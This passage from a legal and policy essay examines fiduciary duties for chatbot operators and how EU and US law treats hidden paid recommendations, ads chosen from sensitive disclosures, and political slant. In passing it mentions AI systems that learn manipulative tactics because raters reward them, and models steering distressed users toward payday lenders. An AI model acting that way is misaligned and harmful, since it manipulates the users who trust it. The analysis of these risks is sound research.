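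The phrase once had a hopeful meaning. In his 2012 book *The Intention Economy*, Doc Searls used it for a market in which customers announce what they want, on their own terms, and sellers compete to supply it. A chatbot could work this way for the woman in Denver by asking moving companies for quotes without identifying her, but whether it does depends on whom the operator is working for.

### Balkin's information fiduciaries

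The law already imposes duties on advisers who know their clients' secrets. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or lawyer, is a person or business that must act in someone else's interest. In 2014, the Yale law professor Jack Balkin began to argue, in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, that companies holding large amounts of personal data should have similar duties. People depend on these companies and can't see how they work, much as patients depend on doctors. Balkin also hoped the idea would help privacy laws survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, since American law already limits what doctors and lawyers may disclose.

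The proposal covers both tilted viewpoints and the use of personal disclosures for advertising. In 2016 Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain warned in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* that the advice companies give can be "inconspicuously warped by the companies' own ideologies" or by outsiders with money or political agendas. They suggested a federal law that companies could opt into. A company that did so would promise not to use personal data to abuse its users' trust, and in return it would be exempt from many state and local privacy laws.

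Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), arguing that directors of a company such as Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Pozen quoted a Delaware court's statement that directors must "treat stockholder welfare as the only end", within the limits of the law. Pozen expects directors to favor shareholders unless a reform leaves them no legal choice.

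Their second objection was that the proposal would not change the business model. Khan and Pozen wrote that a company has little incentive to put users first as long as advertisers are its only paying customers. They feared that Facebook would give up a few outrageous practices, call itself trustworthy and escape tougher rules. Pozen thought Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the idea was reason enough for reformers to hesitate. Khan and Pozen preferred rules like those for public utilities, including limits on the lines of business a company can enter, and taxes on data collection modelled on pollution taxes.

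They also thought Facebook was too unlike a doctor for the analogy to hold. In their summary of the article, they write that doctors need sensitive information to do their work, whereas a social network collects it for profit. Doctors also use their expertise to judge individual cases, while Facebook mainly connects people. A chatbot fits the analogy much better on both points. It can't say how much rent the woman in Denver can afford without knowing her income, and its answer is a judgment about her situation. A third difference remains, since patients usually understand what they have agreed to. According to surveys that Khan and Pozen cite, more than two thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it classified their interests and traits.

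Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that duties to users are fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) argues that the corporation, not its directors personally, would owe the duty to users. Asset managers already operate this way, owing loyalty to clients while their directors answer to shareholders. Richards and Hartzog add that minimum wage laws also cost shareholders money, and directors still have to obey them.

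This answers the legal part of the objection. Directors can't break the law to raise profits, so a clear duty to users would come first. The answer is weaker for vague duties, because a company under pressure to earn more will interpret any unclear rule in its own favour. The conflict is also weaker for some chatbot operators than it was for Facebook. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But users can't sue to enforce that balance.

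Balkin's later position on the business model is more demanding than the 2016 bargain. He now says that fiduciary duties would transform existing business models and must "run with the data", so that anyone who receives the data has the same obligations. He agrees with Khan and Pozen that reformers also need competition law. He would give websites legal immunity for what their users post only if the websites accept fiduciary duties, let other services connect, and allow regulators to inspect their algorithms.

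### A duty of loyalty

Richards and Hartzog go further than Balkin's original bargain. Under their duty of loyalty, a company could not design its products or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. The duty would arise when a company invites people's trust, they make themselves vulnerable by accepting, and the company controls what they see and what happens to their data. A company whose chatbot remembers users' problems easily meets these conditions. Richards and Hartzog also suggest that regulators could use a simple sign of a lasting relationship, such as whether people have to create an account and log in.

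Loyalty could instead mean obedience, as it often does for a lawyer who follows a client's instructions. Richards and Hartzog reject this as the general rule because ordinary users seldom understand the technology well enough to give good instructions, and companies can manufacture their agreement. They accept that a best-interests rule is somewhat paternalistic, so they would apply it only to what people have entrusted to the service. A company running a dating app would have to protect its users' interests in their relationships, but not make sure they brush their teeth. This limit is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because people ask it about all kinds of subjects.

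In one of their examples, a navigation app would be disloyal if it sent a driver the long way round to please an advertiser. A chatbot would be disloyal in the same way if it recommended Alder's fund over a cheaper one because Alder had paid. Neither proposal was written with today's chatbots in mind, so the table shows how their principles would probably apply.

| What the operator does | Balkin's information fiduciary | Richards and Hartzog's duty of loyalty |
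|---|---|---|
| Secretly takes money to recommend Alder over a cheaper fund | Forbidden as an abuse of trust | Forbidden, even if the terms of service allow it |
| Uses last week's talk of divorce to choose an ad | Probably allowed under the 2016 bargain if not abusive | Allowed only if it serves the user and the operator is open about it |
| Adds a hidden lean to suit its owner's politics | Probably forbidden if it exploits what the user has disclosed, otherwise unclear | Forbidden if the owner's interest conflicts with the user's |
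| Trains the chatbot to prolong conversations for ad revenue | Unclear | Forbidden if longer conversations are bad for users |

The second row would matter most to OpenAI and Meta. Richards and Hartzog would not ban targeted ads outright, but they distinguish ads that are relevant because they meet a person's need from ads that are "relevant" because the company thinks it can sell the person something. They call the second kind disloyal, and would put users ahead of advertisers even if this ended some forms of advertising. A moving company's ad might be acceptable when the woman in Denver is looking for a flat, but an ad for an expensive loan, chosen because she seems desperate, would not be. They would also stop companies from using consent forms to escape the duty, so a company could not defend itself by saying that she had accepted the terms.

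Companies would object that nobody can run an ad system on a rule as vague as "best interests". Richards and Hartzog reply that negligence law is vague too, and that courts gradually turned it into workable rules. They add that some vagueness is useful, because a company that is unsure where the legal limit is will stay further from it. That may be true of cautious companies, but a bolder one might test the limit for years, and a court would have to decide, perhaps case by case, whether showing a furniture ad to someone going through a divorce was in that person's best interests.

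Political questions are harder still, because there is no agreed answer to whether supporting the death penalty is in a user's best interests. A duty of loyalty can forbid an operator to slant answers for its own gain, but it doesn't determine which answer is right or what balance is fair. It might also conflict with what users ask for. If conservatives or progressives want one-sided answers, a chatbot could comply, but serving their best interests might require including evidence they would prefer not to hear.

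Both proposals also protect only people who have a relationship with the company, or whose data it holds. A rival fund that the chatbot never mentions would have no claim, and neither would citizens who don't use the chatbot but are affected by an election it influenced. Richards and Hartzog accept that a duty of loyalty can't solve every problem, and want it alongside data protection, consumer and competition law.

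## European and American law on slanted answers and chatbot advertising

Neither EU law nor American federal law imposes a general duty of loyalty on chatbot operators. Both rely on older rules against deceiving consumers, and the EU also has strict rules on personal data and a recent ban on manipulative AI. These laws restrict paid influence much more than political influence.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

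The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first issued in 2025, divide it into four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

- a company supplies or uses an AI system
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
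- the techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- the decision they make as a result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban also requires significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

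The ban can apply even if nobody planned the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative tactics because they earn good ratings in training. But the ban should not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. This approach is closer to Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness than to accounts that require intent.

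Most slanted answers would not meet the Act's threshold of significant harm. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory text, refers to important adverse effects on people's health or financial interests. Someone who changes their vote because of a chatbot's hidden slant has suffered neither kind of harm. The European Commission also mentions harm to society, but mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals.

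Financial losses count, and the Commission considers the number of people affected relevant. But it also wants the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". A biased recommendation that cost 10 million savers $3 each a year would probably fall outside Article 5, even though the losses would total $30 million a year.

Recital 29 also protects ordinary ads by stating that common and lawful commercial practices, including advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high, but its guidelines don't bind the courts, which could interpret the bans more broadly.

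Some chatbot advertising might still qualify. One of the Commission's examples is a system that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in dire financial trouble. This resembles the experiment in which models promoted payday lenders to people who couldn't pay for insulin. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a vulnerable situation under Article 5(1)(b). Grievances and loneliness do not count, because anyone can experience them, though exploiting them could break Article 5(1)(a).

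### Consent and health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no such threshold of harm. For every use of personal data, a company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights don't outweigh.

The Court of Justice applied this test to Meta in July 2023. Meta had been linking people's Facebook accounts to data about what they did on other websites and apps. The court accepted that personalised advertising could be a legitimate interest in principle. But Meta's data collection was so extensive that users' rights outweighed that interest, and the company needed consent. The court added that people who refuse must be able to use an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

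Cornelißen explains that OpenAI asks Europeans for consent before it uses past chats to choose ads, but relies on legitimate interests when it uses only the current chat. OpenAI can argue that reading one conversation is far less intrusive than what Meta did. That argument would be weaker for data from the cookie that tracks ChatGPT users on advertisers' sites, because such tracking is close to the facts of the Meta case.

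Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special-category data, such as information about health. Companies may not use such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. If the woman in the Denver example lived in Dublin and wrote that her divorce had made her depressed, OpenAI would almost certainly need her explicit consent to use that message to choose an ad.

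The court has interpreted health data broadly. In October 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines reveal health data, even when no prescription is needed. It also held in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, Article 9 protects the whole set. People often mention their health and their rent in the same message, so that rule could cover many chats.

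A German court has already applied Article 9 to a chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*, reports that judges in Cologne barred Snap from using people's conversations with its My AI chatbot to target ads. They also prohibited pre-ticked boxes for consent to ads. The ruling comes from one national court and concerns one company.

A user's consent may not allow an operator to use old personal disclosures indefinitely. In a second case against Meta, also decided in October 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that a social network can't use all the personal data it holds for advertising without limiting how long it uses the data or which types it uses. An operator that chose ads based on a five-year-old conversation about a divorce would have to explain why it still needed that conversation.

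### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services according to their type and size. Lawmakers wrote it with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, and lawyers have disagreed about where a chatbot belongs. In October 2025, one expert said in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that ChatGPT didn't seem to fit any of the law's three main categories. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that it was a hybrid. It searches the web like a search engine, but it also hosts custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users can build and share, which makes it partly a platform.

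On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This category covers search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users there, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules.

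Several of the DSA's advertising rules apply to "online platforms", which store what users provide and distribute it to the public. The table shows how this affects ChatGPT.

| Rule | Services it covers | Does it apply to ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| No deceptive or manipulative interface design (Article 25) | Online platforms | Unclear |
| Label each ad and say who paid for it (Article 26) | Online platforms | Unclear |
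| No ads based on profiling with special-category data (Article 26) | Online platforms | Unclear |
| Assess and reduce risks to elections, health and basic rights (Articles 34 and 35) | Very large platforms and search engines | From January 2027 |
| Offer recommendations that don't use profiling (Article 38) | Very large platforms and search engines | From January 2027, but it is unclear how |
| Publish a searchable record of ads (Article 39) | Very large platforms and search engines | From January 2027 |

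The ban on profiling with special-category data is the most important of the unclear rules, because it applies even if the person has consented. It clearly covers ads on Facebook and Instagram, so Meta couldn't target people there using what they told Meta AI about their health. Whether it covers an ad below a private ChatGPT answer is less clear, because that ad goes to one person rather than to the public. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that ChatGPT is partly a platform, OpenAI would have a harder time avoiding the ban.

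Legal scholars also disagree about whether a company is profiling people when it uses what they have told it voluntarily. Some think it isn't, which would put much of what people confide to a chatbot outside the ban. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, reject this view because the GDPR defines profiling by how a company uses data to evaluate a person, regardless of how it got the data. That is the better reading, because the definition covers any automated use of personal data to analyse or predict things such as someone's health or interests.

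Even the rules that clearly apply leave questions open. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, thinks that using stored memories to shape answers counts as profiling, so letting users switch memory off might satisfy Article 38. But even with memory off, a long conversation can reveal someone's job, health and politics. She also wants the public record of ads to include advertisers' context hints, which would show whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations about topics such as symptoms. OpenAI could reply that the record has to cover only the groups of people an ad targets, and that hints describe conversations rather than people.

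The DSA comes closest to regulating a chatbot's political lean through its risk assessments. OpenAI will have to consider how its service could affect elections and public debate and reduce the risks it finds, but these duties do not require neutral answers. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled how far the duties extend to answers the model writes without searching.

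Researchers may gain the most, because those who are approved will be able to request internal data from OpenAI to study these risks, possibly including the records needed to tell whether advertising has influenced how it trains ChatGPT. Outside auditors will also check OpenAI's compliance every year, but early audits of other companies had weaknesses. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found that the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok used inconsistent methods and had little technical depth, including on ads that use sensitive data.

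### Hidden ads and political ads in Europe

The DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote, so the definition excludes other paid content. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues tested this on TikTok with three pairs of simulated accounts, each with a minor and an adult who shared the same interests. Over ten days, they found no sign that TikTok targeted its formal ads at the minors' interests, which the DSA forbids. But paid posts by influencers and brands matched those interests closely, especially when the posts weren't labelled. A similar gap could arise with a chatbot if Alder, the invented fund company, paid bloggers to praise its funds and the chatbot repeated the praise. The chatbot's operator wouldn't have been paid, so the answer wouldn't contain an ad under the DSA's definition.

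An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, covers hidden advertising much better. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes passing off paid promotion as editorial content. Since 2022 the list has also included search results that don't clearly disclose paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. If Alder paid OpenAI for an unlabelled recommendation in an answer based on a web search, the recommendation would almost certainly break the directive, and a regulator wouldn't have to prove significant harm.

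The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which took effect in October 2025, requires labels on political ads and bans targeting them with profiles based on special-category data. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply. The regulation would apply if a party paid a chatbot's operator to make the chatbot favour a candidate. It is much less likely to cover a political slant that comes from the operator's training text or raters, because a political ad normally involves a political actor or a message designed to influence a vote.

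The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act doesn't bind any operator yet.

### Deception and disguised ads in the United States

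The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

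The FTC has applied these rules to disguised ads for decades. Under its 2015 policy, an ad is deceptive if its format misleads people about who is behind it, even if every claim about the product is true. In 2013, FTC staff told search companies to clearly distinguish paid results from unpaid ones, and to disclose the payment aloud if a voice assistant reads the results out. In 2023, staff wrote that people should know when an AI product is steering them toward a company or product because of a commercial relationship.

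An unlabelled paid recommendation would therefore very probably be deceptive. Salvi and colleagues' eBook experiment would help the FTC prove the deception, since most people didn't notice the unlabelled chatbot's bias. Even a label might not be enough, because the FTC expects disclosures to be clear and conspicuous, and many people in Tang and colleagues' experiment missed labelled ads.

Companies can also create legal duties for themselves by making promises. OpenAI says publicly that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that became false and people had relied on it, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. In 2023 the FTC acted against GoodRx, a discount service for medicines, and BetterHelp, an online therapy company, for passing health information to advertising companies after promising to keep it private.

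However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and the $1 billion penalty in the Amazon case depended on a separate law about online subscriptions. The FTC must also discover the payment, which is difficult if the only visible sign is that the chatbot names Alder slightly more often than its rivals.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and xAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Its main concern was children and teenagers, but it also asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they use or share what people say in conversations. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it wasn't accusing any company of breaking the law.

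In January 2026, soon after OpenAI announced its ads, Senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies about the risks of deceptive advertising and the use of sensitive conversations. Such letters impose no duties, but they can embarrass a company into giving public answers, and the FTC could later hold the company to them.

### State privacy and chatbot laws

The strictest American rules on chatbot ads come from the states. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots requires them to identify ads and disclose sponsorships. It also forbids operators to use what someone types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except for ads for the chatbot itself. This would block almost all ads based on personal disclosures, but the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, so it wouldn't apply to an ordinary request for advice about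 rent.

Other chatbot laws deal with different risks. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to have procedures for users who mention suicide and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't restrict advertising.

General privacy laws matter more for ChatGPT and Meta AI. In Colorado, companies need consent to use data that reveal a physical or mental health condition, and accepting broad terms of service doesn't count as consent. If the woman in Denver wrote that she was depressed, an operator would need her consent before using that disclosure for ads. Washington State has a similar law on health data, and people there can sue companies that break it.

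Her original message about the divorce and the rent has much less protection. Colorado lets people opt out of targeted advertising, but the law's definition of that term excludes ads based on what people do on a company's own websites and apps, so an operator can use her conversations to choose the ads inside its own service.

Some of these state rules may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and a rule about labelling ads doesn't require a model to alter truthful answers.

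### The free-speech objection

An American law that required chatbots to be politically balanced would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that limited how social networks could remove or demote posts. Most of the justices reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards, and that the government can't interfere just to achieve what it considers a better balance. That reasoning seems to protect a company's instructions to its own chatbot at least as well as it protects a feed of other people's posts.

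The argument isn't conclusive, because a language model can produce answers that nobody at the company chose or expected. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody* about feeds controlled by an algorithm. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was protected speech. But users also have a right to receive information, so a law could raise free-speech problems even if the model has no rights.

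The objection is much weaker for advertising, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech and courts generally allow laws that require factual disclosures such as "Sponsored". American law can therefore forbid an operator from selling a hidden recommendation for a pension fund, but the First Amendment probably protects an operator that secretly favors a political candidate without being paid.

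Officials can also misuse the claim that a chatbot's slant is deceptive. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested such answers might break the state's consumer-protection law. But a ranking of presidents is largely an opinion, and a company that feared such investigations might change its chatbot's answers to suit whoever was in office.

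### The order on "woke AI"

The federal government has more freedom when it buys AI than when it regulates it. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order covering language models bought by federal agencies. Under its two principles, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

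In guidance issued on 11 December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. Users also need a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail, for example about training and tests for bias, but the guidance discourages them from demanding sensitive technical information such as a model's weights. A company that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and may have to pay for replacing its model.

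There is a good case for such a policy. Civil servants may use these models to summarise evidence or draft letters to the public, and taxpayers of every party pay for them. Several tests have found that most leading models lean left, and the order cites a real failure, when Google's Gemini changed the race of historical figures in pictures. Companies remain free to sell any model they like to buyers other than the government. They can also comply by disclosing the judgments built into their models, for example by sharing the system prompt, which is more than most operators tell the public.

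Critics object that the order itself isn't neutral. The only example of dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. These concepts are partly subjects of research, so a truthful answer about them may sometimes support the side the administration dislikes. If officials decide which answers count as dogma, they can use the order to introduce a slant of their own.

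The order could also affect ordinary users. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts may adjust the model it sells to everyone. The risk of having to pay for a model's replacement gives the company a reason to go further than the order requires. No court would have ordered the change, and users would have no way of knowing about it.

The government's treatment of Grok has added to these doubts. In August 2025 Public Citizen and other campaign groups asked the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it failed the order's test. The next month the government agreed to offer it for 42 cents per agency. The guidance didn't exist yet, so this doesn't prove that the government applies the order unfairly. A fair test would be whether agencies also reject a model that leans toward the president's views.

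### Three cases under both systems

The table shows how these rules apply to three operators. The first secretly instructs its chatbot to mention the cost to employers whenever wages come up, the second takes money from Alder for an unlabelled recommendation, and the third chooses an ad because a user has said she is depressed.

| Case | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed lean | Mostly untouched, although very large services must assess risks to elections | Mostly untouched, and probably protected as speech |
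| Undisclosed paid recommendation | Clearly unlawful under consumer law | Very probably unlawful as deception |
| Ad chosen from a health disclosure | Clearly unlawful without explicit consent. With consent, unlawful on a platform that uses profiling, and arguable on ChatGPT | Unlawful without consent in some states. Elsewhere it depends mainly on what the operator has promised |

An undisclosed slant could become unlawful if the operator lied about it. If a company sold its chatbot to schools as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one party, both European and American regulators could argue that it had misled its customers. A vague slogan such as xAI's "maximally truth-seeking" would be much harder to challenge, because it is difficult to prove false.

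The Alder recommendation is the clearest case, but only if Alder paid for it. Suppose the operator instead trains a ChatGPT-style chatbot to end its answers by offering to recommend products, so that more conversations have room for ads. The rules on hidden advertising probably don't apply, because no advertiser has bought a particular answer. A regulator could still call the design unfair, but would have to show that it harmed users or distorted their decisions.

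The health case depends on what counts as a disclosure about health. "I'm depressed" clearly counts, but someone might only ask how to sleep better or whether it is normal to cry every day. European courts would probably protect a health inference that an operator drew from such questions, and Colorado's rules cover some inferences too. It would be harder to argue that the operator had used health data if its software had only learned that people who ask about sleep tend to buy expensive retreats, and had never labelled them as unwell.
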